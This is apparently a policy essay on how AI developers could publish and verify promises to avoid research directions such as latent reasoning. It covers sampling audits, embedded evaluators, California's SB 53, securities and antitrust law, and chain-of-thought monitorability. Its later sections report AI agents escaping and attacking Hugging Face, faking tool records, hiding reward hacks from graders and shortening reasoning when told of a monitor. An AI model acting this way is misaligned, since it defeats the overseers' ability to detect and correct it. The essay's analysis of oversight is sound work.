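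Protected whistleblowing relies on employees who already know whether the research is being done. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives people who report violations 10% to 30% of the money it collects as a result, and has paid out more than $2 billion since the programme began in 2010. Larkspur could let its staff report directly to an outside evaluator and promise not to punish them for it. In the insulin race, the technician whose rumour reached the safety committee might have given an outside investigator the missing details in confidence. Whistleblowing is weakest where few people know about the work, or where those who do don't realise that it breaks a promise. A lack of reports is therefore better evidence that no large project exists than that no small one does.

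These methods miss different things, which is a good reason to combine them. A review of the jobs on the job list would be more convincing if the head of computing attested that the list was complete, and a whistleblower might know of a job that was left off.

### How many jobs should an evaluator examine?

Even a cooperative company runs too many experiments for people to read them all, so evaluators would have to sample. Suppose that 0.1% of Larkspur's computing jobs are forbidden, and that a reviewer who examines a forbidden job recognises it 80% of the time. Each randomly chosen job then has a probability of 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008 of exposing a violation. The probability of finding at least one violation in *n* jobs is

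1 − (1 − 0.0008)<sup>*n*</sup>

This reaches 95% when *n* is about 3,740. The required sample hardly depends on the size of the company. If Larkspur runs a million jobs a year, the evaluator needs to examine fewer than four in every thousand.

However, 0.1% of a million is 1,000 forbidden jobs, which is a substantial research programme. If there were only ten, the same sample would have about a 3% chance of catching one. To raise that chance to 95%, the evaluator would have to examine about 324,000 jobs, nearly a third of the total. No small team could examine that many by hand, but an automated reviewer might examine every job.

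False alarms add to the work. If the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of permitted jobs, a sample of 3,740 will produce about 37 false alarms along with three real violations. Somebody has to investigate all 40, which probably means questioning the researchers and reading their code.

An evaluator could sample jobs in proportion to the computing they use, instead of giving each an equal chance. If the forbidden jobs are unusually large and account for 1% of all computing, about 373 draws are enough for a 95% chance of catching one. But the method is poor at finding small experiments. For the same chance of catching a project that used eight chips out of 100,000, the evaluator would need about 46,800 draws.

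The calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent. If the reviewer recognises four kinds of forbidden experiment and never recognises a fifth, a larger sample won't reveal the fifth kind. Before relying on the 80%, the evaluator should test the reviewer on known examples of every kind the entry covers.

A clean sample also applies only to the list it came from. If Larkspur's list leaves out a whole cluster, the evaluator can examine every listed job and learn nothing about that cluster, just as the IAEA's inspectors at Tuwaitha learned nothing about the buildings they did not inspect. The evaluator should therefore check the list first, for example by comparing the total computing it shows with the number of chips the company owns.

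### What evaluators can see and publish today

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with nearly the same access inside a developer as an employee. Until this autumn, evaluators had much less access. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal report. Anthropic could veto its publication but made no redactions.

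In October Anthropic gave a team from METR employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators are meant to see that information and share their conclusions. The company also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic can require METR's six staff to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that it cannot veto their reports.

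METR's first major study under this kind of access, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

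METR's access to Anthropic was extensive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes how much computing Anthropic used for different kinds of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal forecasts and interviews with staff. An evaluator checking that a developer is not doing certain research would want some of the same material, especially the breakdown of computing.

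Readers saw much less of the evidence than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, and it had the right to tell readers that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A check on an abstention would probably also produce a public verdict based on confidential evidence. Juniper would then have to trust METR's judgement instead of Larkspur's word, which is an improvement as long as Juniper considers METR competent and independent.

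Outside review has already shown how access to private documents can correct a public claim. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, where it called it plausible that the overall speed-up did exceed 2. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, which it could not have done without figures from the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

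### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced pilot agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for publication, disputes and conversations with employees. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, agreed in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

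Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI has to approve each reviewer but does not pay them. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers can see where the reviewers wanted to look and could not.

Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request the redaction of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction would be a serious problem for checking that a company is not doing research it promised to avoid, because a prototype that breaks the promise may never leave the company. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management would at least hear about such a prototype.

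Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the publication terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so.

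That rule resembles Scher's attestations, but OpenAI makes the statement as a company, whereas Scher would have several employees sign individually. It also limits how evaluators can use what staff tell them. If an engineer told Apollo in conversation about a forbidden project, Apollo would need other evidence or OpenAI's confirmation before it could publish the claim.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It also expects to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. Goodfire will study the internals of models to help OpenAI find and fix problems in training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned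 it down. The critic who questioned Goodfire's promise in the forum exchange had predicted such an attempt.

### Has anyone asked them to verify an abstention?

Evaluators with published assignments at Anthropic or OpenAI examine how models behave, how well monitoring works and how fast research is progressing. None of these assignments appears to include checking that a developer is staying out of a line of research, and METR's list of its publications up to 5 November contains no such check either.

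Apollo comes closest because one of the claims it will assess, that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use, is a claim that something is absent. Apollo will have to search records of what the models did, decide how much of the total it has covered and explain what it could have missed. Checking an abstention would require the same skills, but the evaluator would be examining the choices of the people who run the company rather than looking for misconduct by models. Apollo will also assess the claim that reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, which bears on the danger of latent reasoning. But OpenAI could satisfy that claim today while experimenting with latent reasoning in a separate project.

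Some people think formal verification is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) responds to calls for outsiders to verify companies' promises to slow down. Cotra, who works at METR, considers that a valuable role but worries about "putting the cart before the horse", because companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could prove or disprove. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control.

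An abstention can avoid part of this problem. To check that Larkspur is not training latent-reasoning models above a certain size, an evaluator needs to know what counts as such a model and what Larkspur is training, but not how dangerous the models would be. Cotra's objection still applies to a vague entry. Even with full access, METR could not decide whether a company was avoiding "irresponsible" research on self-improvement.

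Anthropic's 14-day wait would be a good first test, because it covers one model for a short period and Anthropic already has evaluators on site. METR could confirm the date when training finished, get a list of every use of the new model during the next two weeks, and check whether any of those uses served research on more capable models. The exception for safety and security work would be the hardest part to check. Amodei has proposed that the law require embedded evaluators and speed limits on self-improvement, but neither he nor METR appears to have published terms for checking Anthropic's wait.

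Checking 3,740 jobs by hand, at 15 minutes each, would take one person about 23 working weeks. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks, or roughly 28 working weeks, so a single sample would have used up most of the team's time. An automated reviewer could do the first reading, and METR could then investigate the jobs it flagged and reread a smaller random selection by hand.

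## What makes a developer keep a published abstention?

An evaluator who finds forbidden jobs in Larkspur's logs can report them but cannot make Larkspur stop. If nobody else can either, the abstention lasts only as long as Larkspur wants it to. AI companies have made many voluntary promises to governments, and their record shows which kinds they tend to keep.

### The record on voluntary promises

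In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated images. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers scored every company independently. They disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled those.

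The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83%, Anthropic at 80% and Apple lowest at 13%. All of them reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Secrecy may explain part of that, because the researchers gave credit only for published evidence, and a company with excellent security has reason not to describe it. Vague wording was also a problem. It is hard to say what fulfils a commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams", and only two companies got credit for it.

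The companies scored highest, 92%, on labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half of them made no models of that kind and got full marks automatically. Lists of abstentions could mislead in the same way. A company that never wanted to train a latent-reasoning model would easily keep a promise not to, and its perfect record would not show how it behaves when a promise is hard to keep.

The promise companies made at a Seoul summit in May 2024 came closer to an abstention. Twenty companies eventually agreed to publish a safety framework defining the risks they would consider intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below that level. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not published a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, had earlier judged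 that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta and xAI, fell short of some part of the promise.

The frameworks that companies did publish commit them to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management, including practice in nuclear power and aviation. Scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. They measure what companies promised, not whether they kept their word. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for a decision to pause development, so a company can hardly break its promise.

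The promises companies kept best were ones outsiders could see being kept, and keeping them often helped the company's business. An abstention has neither advantage. The one advantage a company can add is precise wording, but that helps only if someone has the power to enforce it.

### What California's law would do with an entry

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the state's attorney general some of that power. Its strictest rules apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under *section 22757.15*, only the attorney general can sue over violations, which include a company's failure to follow its own framework and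 carry a penalty of up to $1 million each.

California could probably enforce Larkspur's promise not to train latent-reasoning models if the company wrote it into this framework. The framework has to describe how the company reduces catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally gets around oversight. Declining to train a model whose reasoning nobody can read is one way to reduce that risk.

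Other entries, such as a promise not to build AI that seems conscious, would fit less well. The law's definition of a catastrophic risk, as quoted by the law firm Latham & Watkins, requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few listed ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading control, and the promise would be hard to connect to any of them.

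Legal coverage of small experiments is also doubtful. The law requires a framework only for frontier models, and a latent-reasoning prototype trained with 10<sup>21</sup> calculations would be 100,000 times below the threshold. Larkspur could still promise in its framework not to build one, but a court would have to decide whether breaking a promise the law never required is a violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as one.

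Larkspur would be freer to depart from its abstention if it published it in a blog post instead, because the duty to comply covers only the framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A sincere promise that Larkspur later abandons was not false when Larkspur made it, but the statement "We are not training such a model" would be false if Larkspur published it while training one. An entry is therefore easier to enforce if the company regularly restates it as a description of what it is currently doing, as the employees who sign attestations would.

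Even an entry in the framework binds Larkspur only until it removes the entry. The law gives a company that makes a material change 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Larkspur could delete the entry on 1 March, start training on 2 March and tell the public on 31 March. The law does not impose a waiting period or require anyone's approval. It does require the company to give a reason, which would have been useful when Google deleted its list of applications.

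The penalty is also small. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exemption. A $1 million fine would add 1% to the cost of a $100 million training run. The company might fear the publicity and legal discovery more than the fine. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out that the whole law would lapse if Congress overrode state AI laws.

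An early dispute shows how much the wording of a commitment matters. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and The Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against misbehaviour that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

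New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach, so an abstention in a published framework should bind a company in much the same way. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state is also setting up an office to oversee developers, and that office may notice a deleted entry sooner than a busy attorney general would. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

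A company that wants to bind itself more tightly can sign an agreement with someone able to sue. OpenAI did this in 2025, when it needed California's approval to restructure. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report, says the binding agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. An abstention in such an agreement would be harder to drop, because the company would need the other side's consent. But few companies will sign one unless they want something in return.

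### Promises that mislead customers

General laws against deception cover more than SB 53 does, and California used them first. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The statutes cited at the head of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concern unfair competition and public nuisance.

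The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. It adds that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, OpenAI disputes the case and says it published technical reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

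The case matters for abstentions because the disputed assurances were about research inside the company, not about a product on sale. If Bonta wins on that point, a company that falsely says it is staying out of a line of research could face the same kind of claim.

An older California case supports the same conclusion. In 1998 the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike over its public replies to criticism of its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that it was taking part in a political debate. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the statements were commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. Nike later settled, so no court decided whether the claims were false.

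At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against statements that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. That effect would be hard to show, since few people choose a chatbot because its developer has given up latent reasoning. A bank that wanted to read its AI agents' reasoning might, so Larkspur would strengthen a future case against itself by advertising the abstention to banks. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can seek an order against the company, and penalties if the company breaks the order.

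### Promises that mislead investors

Securities law has mattered more since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. A listed company may not make an untrue statement about a fact that a reasonable investor would consider important. An abstention meets this test more easily than the consumer law test, since investors care a great deal about which technologies a company is giving up. Private investors can also sue under securities law, whereas only the attorney general can enforce SB 53.

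Investors can also claim much more. Suppose Larkspur is publicly traded and falsely says it has stopped risky research, which raises its share price by $2, and the price falls by $2 when the truth comes out. Investors who bought 100 million shares in between could claim about $200 million, or 200 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

However, they would have to prove that Larkspur made a definite claim and either knew it was false or was reckless about it. Shareholders of Hewlett-Packard sued after a scandal involving its chief executive, arguing that his conduct made the company's published code of ethics misleading. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2017 because it considered such codes aspirational. A court would probably treat "We take a cautious approach to self-improving AI" the same way, but Anthropic's 14-day wait is specific enough to test.

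Here too, statements about the present are riskier for the company than promises. US law gives listed companies some protection for statements about their plans if they attach meaningful warnings that the plans may change. That protection doesn't cover statements about what the company is doing now, or statements made in connection with an initial public offering. In an initial public offering, a company can be liable for a false statement in its registration documents even if it made an honest mistake.

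### Why liability can make companies say less

All of these laws create more legal risk for companies that speak than for those that stay silent. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held, in a case about the infrastructure company Macquarie, that investors can sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule only if it made something the company said misleading. Investors may therefore have a case against a developer that publishes ten abstentions and breaks one, but probably not against a developer that publishes none and does all ten kinds of research.

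After losing in California's Supreme Court, Nike decided not to publish its next corporate responsibility report. Critics therefore couldn't accuse it of making false statements in that report, but they also learned less about its factories.

Honest reasons also put a developer at risk because opponents can quote them in court. In November 2026 the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Anthropic's share registration documents from the same week, which warned that insurers might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Investors could have sued Anthropic if it had hidden that risk. Opponents could just as easily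 quote an entry such as "this research could kill thousands of people" if the company later did something similar.

Legislators could reduce the advantage of staying silent by requiring every large developer to answer the same question about the same research directions. METR asked four companies such a question about neuralese. SB 53 similarly requires every large developer to publish a safety framework. It lets companies redact trade secrets and details that threaten public safety if they describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years. The same rule would suit the confidential part of an entry.

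*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence about AI risks for later laws. On that view, the law would defeat its own purpose if it frightened companies into putting less in their frameworks. This is an argument for the good-faith exemption, even though the exemption makes broken promises harder to punish.

### Whether the White House Accord reaches declined research

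The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

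None of these reported requirements obliges a company to say what research it declines. An auditor could still check an abstention if the company made it an internal control, for example by requiring the head of its computing cluster to refuse certain jobs. The auditor would then test that rule like any other. Whether companies have to write such rules depends on the January standards. A company that ignored its commitments under the Accord would face no obvious penalty, though it could be liable under consumer or securities law if it said it was complying.

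### Why rivals cannot simply agree to abstain

A shared abstention would address the worry that a rival will do the research anyway. But competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit competition between them, and companies compete through research as well as prices. Two cases about cars show how regulators have treated agreements to hold back technology.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution-control equipment for cars. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a public problem, with shared patents, but the government said they had used it to delay the equipment. They settled that autumn without admitting wrongdoing, accepted a ban on such agreements and had to license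 existing patents free of charge.

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of about €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. Engineers from the companies had met regularly to discuss systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. The companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and reached an understanding that none of them would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based entirely on limits to technical development, with no price-fixing or market-sharing.

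The carmakers held back technology that would have made the air cleaner, while Larkspur and Juniper would be holding back something they considered dangerous. That difference should help them, but it may not be enough. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineers' society's ban on price competition among its members. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Larkspur and Juniper would face the same objection if they argued that racing each other was making AI unsafe. They would do better to present their agreement as a narrow safety standard, since courts have tolerated many of those. How a court would treat a pact not to do hazardous research is unsettled.

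The table compares four forms that Larkspur's abstention could take.

| Form | What Larkspur announces | Competition-law risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral** | "We will not train latent-reasoning models." | Low, if Larkspur decides alone | Juniper may exploit it |
| **Conditional on a law** | "We will stop when the law requires every developer to stop." | Low | It has no effect until the law passes |
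| **Conditional on rivals** | "We will abstain for as long as Juniper does." | Uncertain | It may look like an offer to collude |
| **Agreement** | "Larkspur and Juniper have agreed to abstain." | High without government authority | It exposes both to lawsuits |

Publishing an abstention that depends on a rival's conduct is risky because the statement can amount to an invitation to collude. In 2004 the chief executive of Valassis, one of two American publishers of coupon inserts for newspapers, told analysts on a conference call that the company would stop undercutting its competitor, but would go back to cutting prices if the competitor did not respond in kind. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, without alleging that the competitor had accepted, and Valassis settled in 2006. Larkspur's conditional promise would have the same structure, though it would concern safety instead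 of prices. Publishing such promises gives companies the assurance they need to abstain, but it also gives plaintiffs evidence of an agreement. The consumers who sued four AI companies over an alleged pact to slow down are already using public statements as evidence.

Larkspur can lower the risk by deciding on its own, addressing the public instead of Juniper, and tying the condition to something other than Juniper's reply, such as an independent evaluator's published findings. The evaluator should publish those findings to everyone at once. If it carried private assurances from one company to the other, a court might treat it as the go-between in a conspiracy.

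Anthropic has taken the second route in the table for its longer wait, since Amodei wants a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. A doctrine that the Supreme Court set out in 1961 allows American companies to lobby together for such a law, even if the law would restrict competition. They may not use the campaign to disguise a private agreement to start waiting before the law takes effect.

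Governments can also authorise an agreement before a general law exists. The US Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, though its answer would not stop private lawsuits. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, companies may generally agree to comply with a sufficiently precise prohibition in a binding international treaty, but no such treaty covers AI research yet.

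On 3 September 2026 five state legislators who sponsored the AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois called on all frontier developers to set up a pacing framework immediately. They want it "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable" but do not mention competition law (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). A state can protect private agreements from federal antitrust law only through a clear policy that it actively supervises, so the companies could not rely on the legislators' statement in court.

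## What would a complete entry look like for one research direction?

So far Larkspur's promise has been a single sentence: "We will not train latent-reasoning models." An evaluator or a court could do little with it, because it doesn't define latent reasoning or specify whether small experiments count, what evidence the company will provide and how long the promise lasts. A complete entry has to settle all of this. Latent reasoning is a good example to work through because researchers have already argued about where the limit should be and proposed a way to measure it.

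### Why overseers want readable reasoning

Overseers read chains of thought to catch models planning something they should not. "Monitorability" is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing, especially whether it will cause harm. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading chains of thought can be far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone.

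Investigators relied on reading the agents' chains of thought after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called this one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. The agents had also faked some records of their use of other software. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a warning from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that agents capable of extensive latent reasoning could have built an elaborate false account of events without revealing it in their written reasoning. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) also see this as a question of accountability. In *Suspicious Minds*, they argue that AI must not become more capable if that makes it harder to scrutinise.

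In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called monitoring a model's chain of thought promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. They asked frontier developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

### Why developers are tempted to give it up

An ordinary model passes each token once through a stack of layers, each of which performs a round of mathematical operations, and then produces the next token. A looped transformer repeats some of its layers several times before producing each token, so it does more computation per token without needing more layers.

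Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, a large saving when business customers are complaining about their AI bills. Hiding some of the reasoning also makes it harder to distil a model, that is, to train a smaller model on its outputs. American companies accuse Chinese competitors of copying their models this way.

Looping is a mild form of latent reasoning, because the model still writes a token after a limited number of repetitions. Meta's experimental COCONUT design goes much further. It can feed the model's internal state back into the first layer for many steps in a row without writing any text.

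The savings may be smaller in the largest models. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes an AI-written summary of the published research, which reports that the largest looped model so far uses only two loops. Some looped models also become unpredictable when they run more loops than they did in training. If frontier models have the same limits, Larkspur would give up little by ruling out dozens of loops. But its rivals may know of better, unpublished methods.

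### What companies disclose about training

A developer can also lose readable reasoning without changing a model's design. In reinforcement learning, graders, often other AI models, score a model's work. If a grader sees the chain of thought and lowers the score for any mention of cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

Google measured this effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. The share of reward hacks (ways of getting a high score without properly doing the task) that the model left out of its chain of thought rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where graders could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

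Companies have been slow to say whether they train their models this way. In late 2025 OpenAI said it had put no direct training pressure on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI said nothing. Anthropic's detailed system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a section on whether the model's reasoning was faithful, but left this question out. Anthropic answered it for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 after critics complained, then left it out of the Opus 4.5 card again.

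OpenAI's wording was also less reassuring than it sounded, because a company could use a safety technique that rewards certain chains of thought, never study the side effects, and still truthfully say it knew of no direct pressure to hide anything.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (January 2026) recommended, as an industry norm, that developers should, "all else equal", prefer designs that need written reasoning for long problems, at least until other methods of looking inside a model provide as much insight. They should also prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice", and should publish tests of monitorability. But under the brief, other considerations may override several of these recommendations, so a developer could follow it and still choose latent reasoning.

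Later in 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders could see chains of thought during some of the training of its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that Anthropic made the same mistake with Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether the accident damaged monitorability. An entry therefore needs a rule for reporting such accidents.

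### OpenAI's account of Astra

In March 2026 OpenAI published the study *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. A model that cannot control what it writes while reasoning will have difficulty deceiving someone who reads that reasoning. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported that its new model was much better at controlling its chain of thought.

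OpenAI gave its models exam questions and told them how to reason, for example by avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. Longer chains of thought are harder to control, so it compared chains of similar length. Among those of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI told the models to think about anything except the question, which concerned a "masked man on the white horse". Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug in its chain of thought, then gave the right answer.

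Astra's chains of thought were also less informative when nobody asked it to hide anything. A monitor that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote almost nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. According to the card, as quoted by Gizmodo, just telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately.

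Monitoring still worked in important ways. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a hard task inside unrelated text. When OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly sabotage its systems, a specialised monitor that saw both the model's reasoning and its actions caught nearly every successful attempt. OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave that as a reason for releasing Astra.

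OpenAI promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It did not give the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra came to it or whether the next model exceeds it.

### What made Astra harder to read?

Much of the alarm about Astra came from The Information's report that OpenAI had built it with loops. According to Kahn, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Hashim reports that Greenblatt called it possibly the worst development for AI safety so far, if true. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 paper asking developers to protect monitorability.

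Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, was less worried about the technique. He argued that repeating layers does not itself suppress the chain of thought. Adding loops may reduce how much a model needs to write, he said, but so may making the model larger.

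Later research from OpenAI supports part of his argument. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing, but better initial training does too. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The study uses imperfect proxies for monitorability, but it concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. In a post published on 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models which predict text better can also do more without writing down their reasoning, and calls on every frontier developer to publish how the two abilities are related in its own models.

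Larkspur could therefore keep its promise fully and still find its models' reasoning harder to follow each year. The entry would remove one cause of the problem, probably the one that could worsen it most suddenly.

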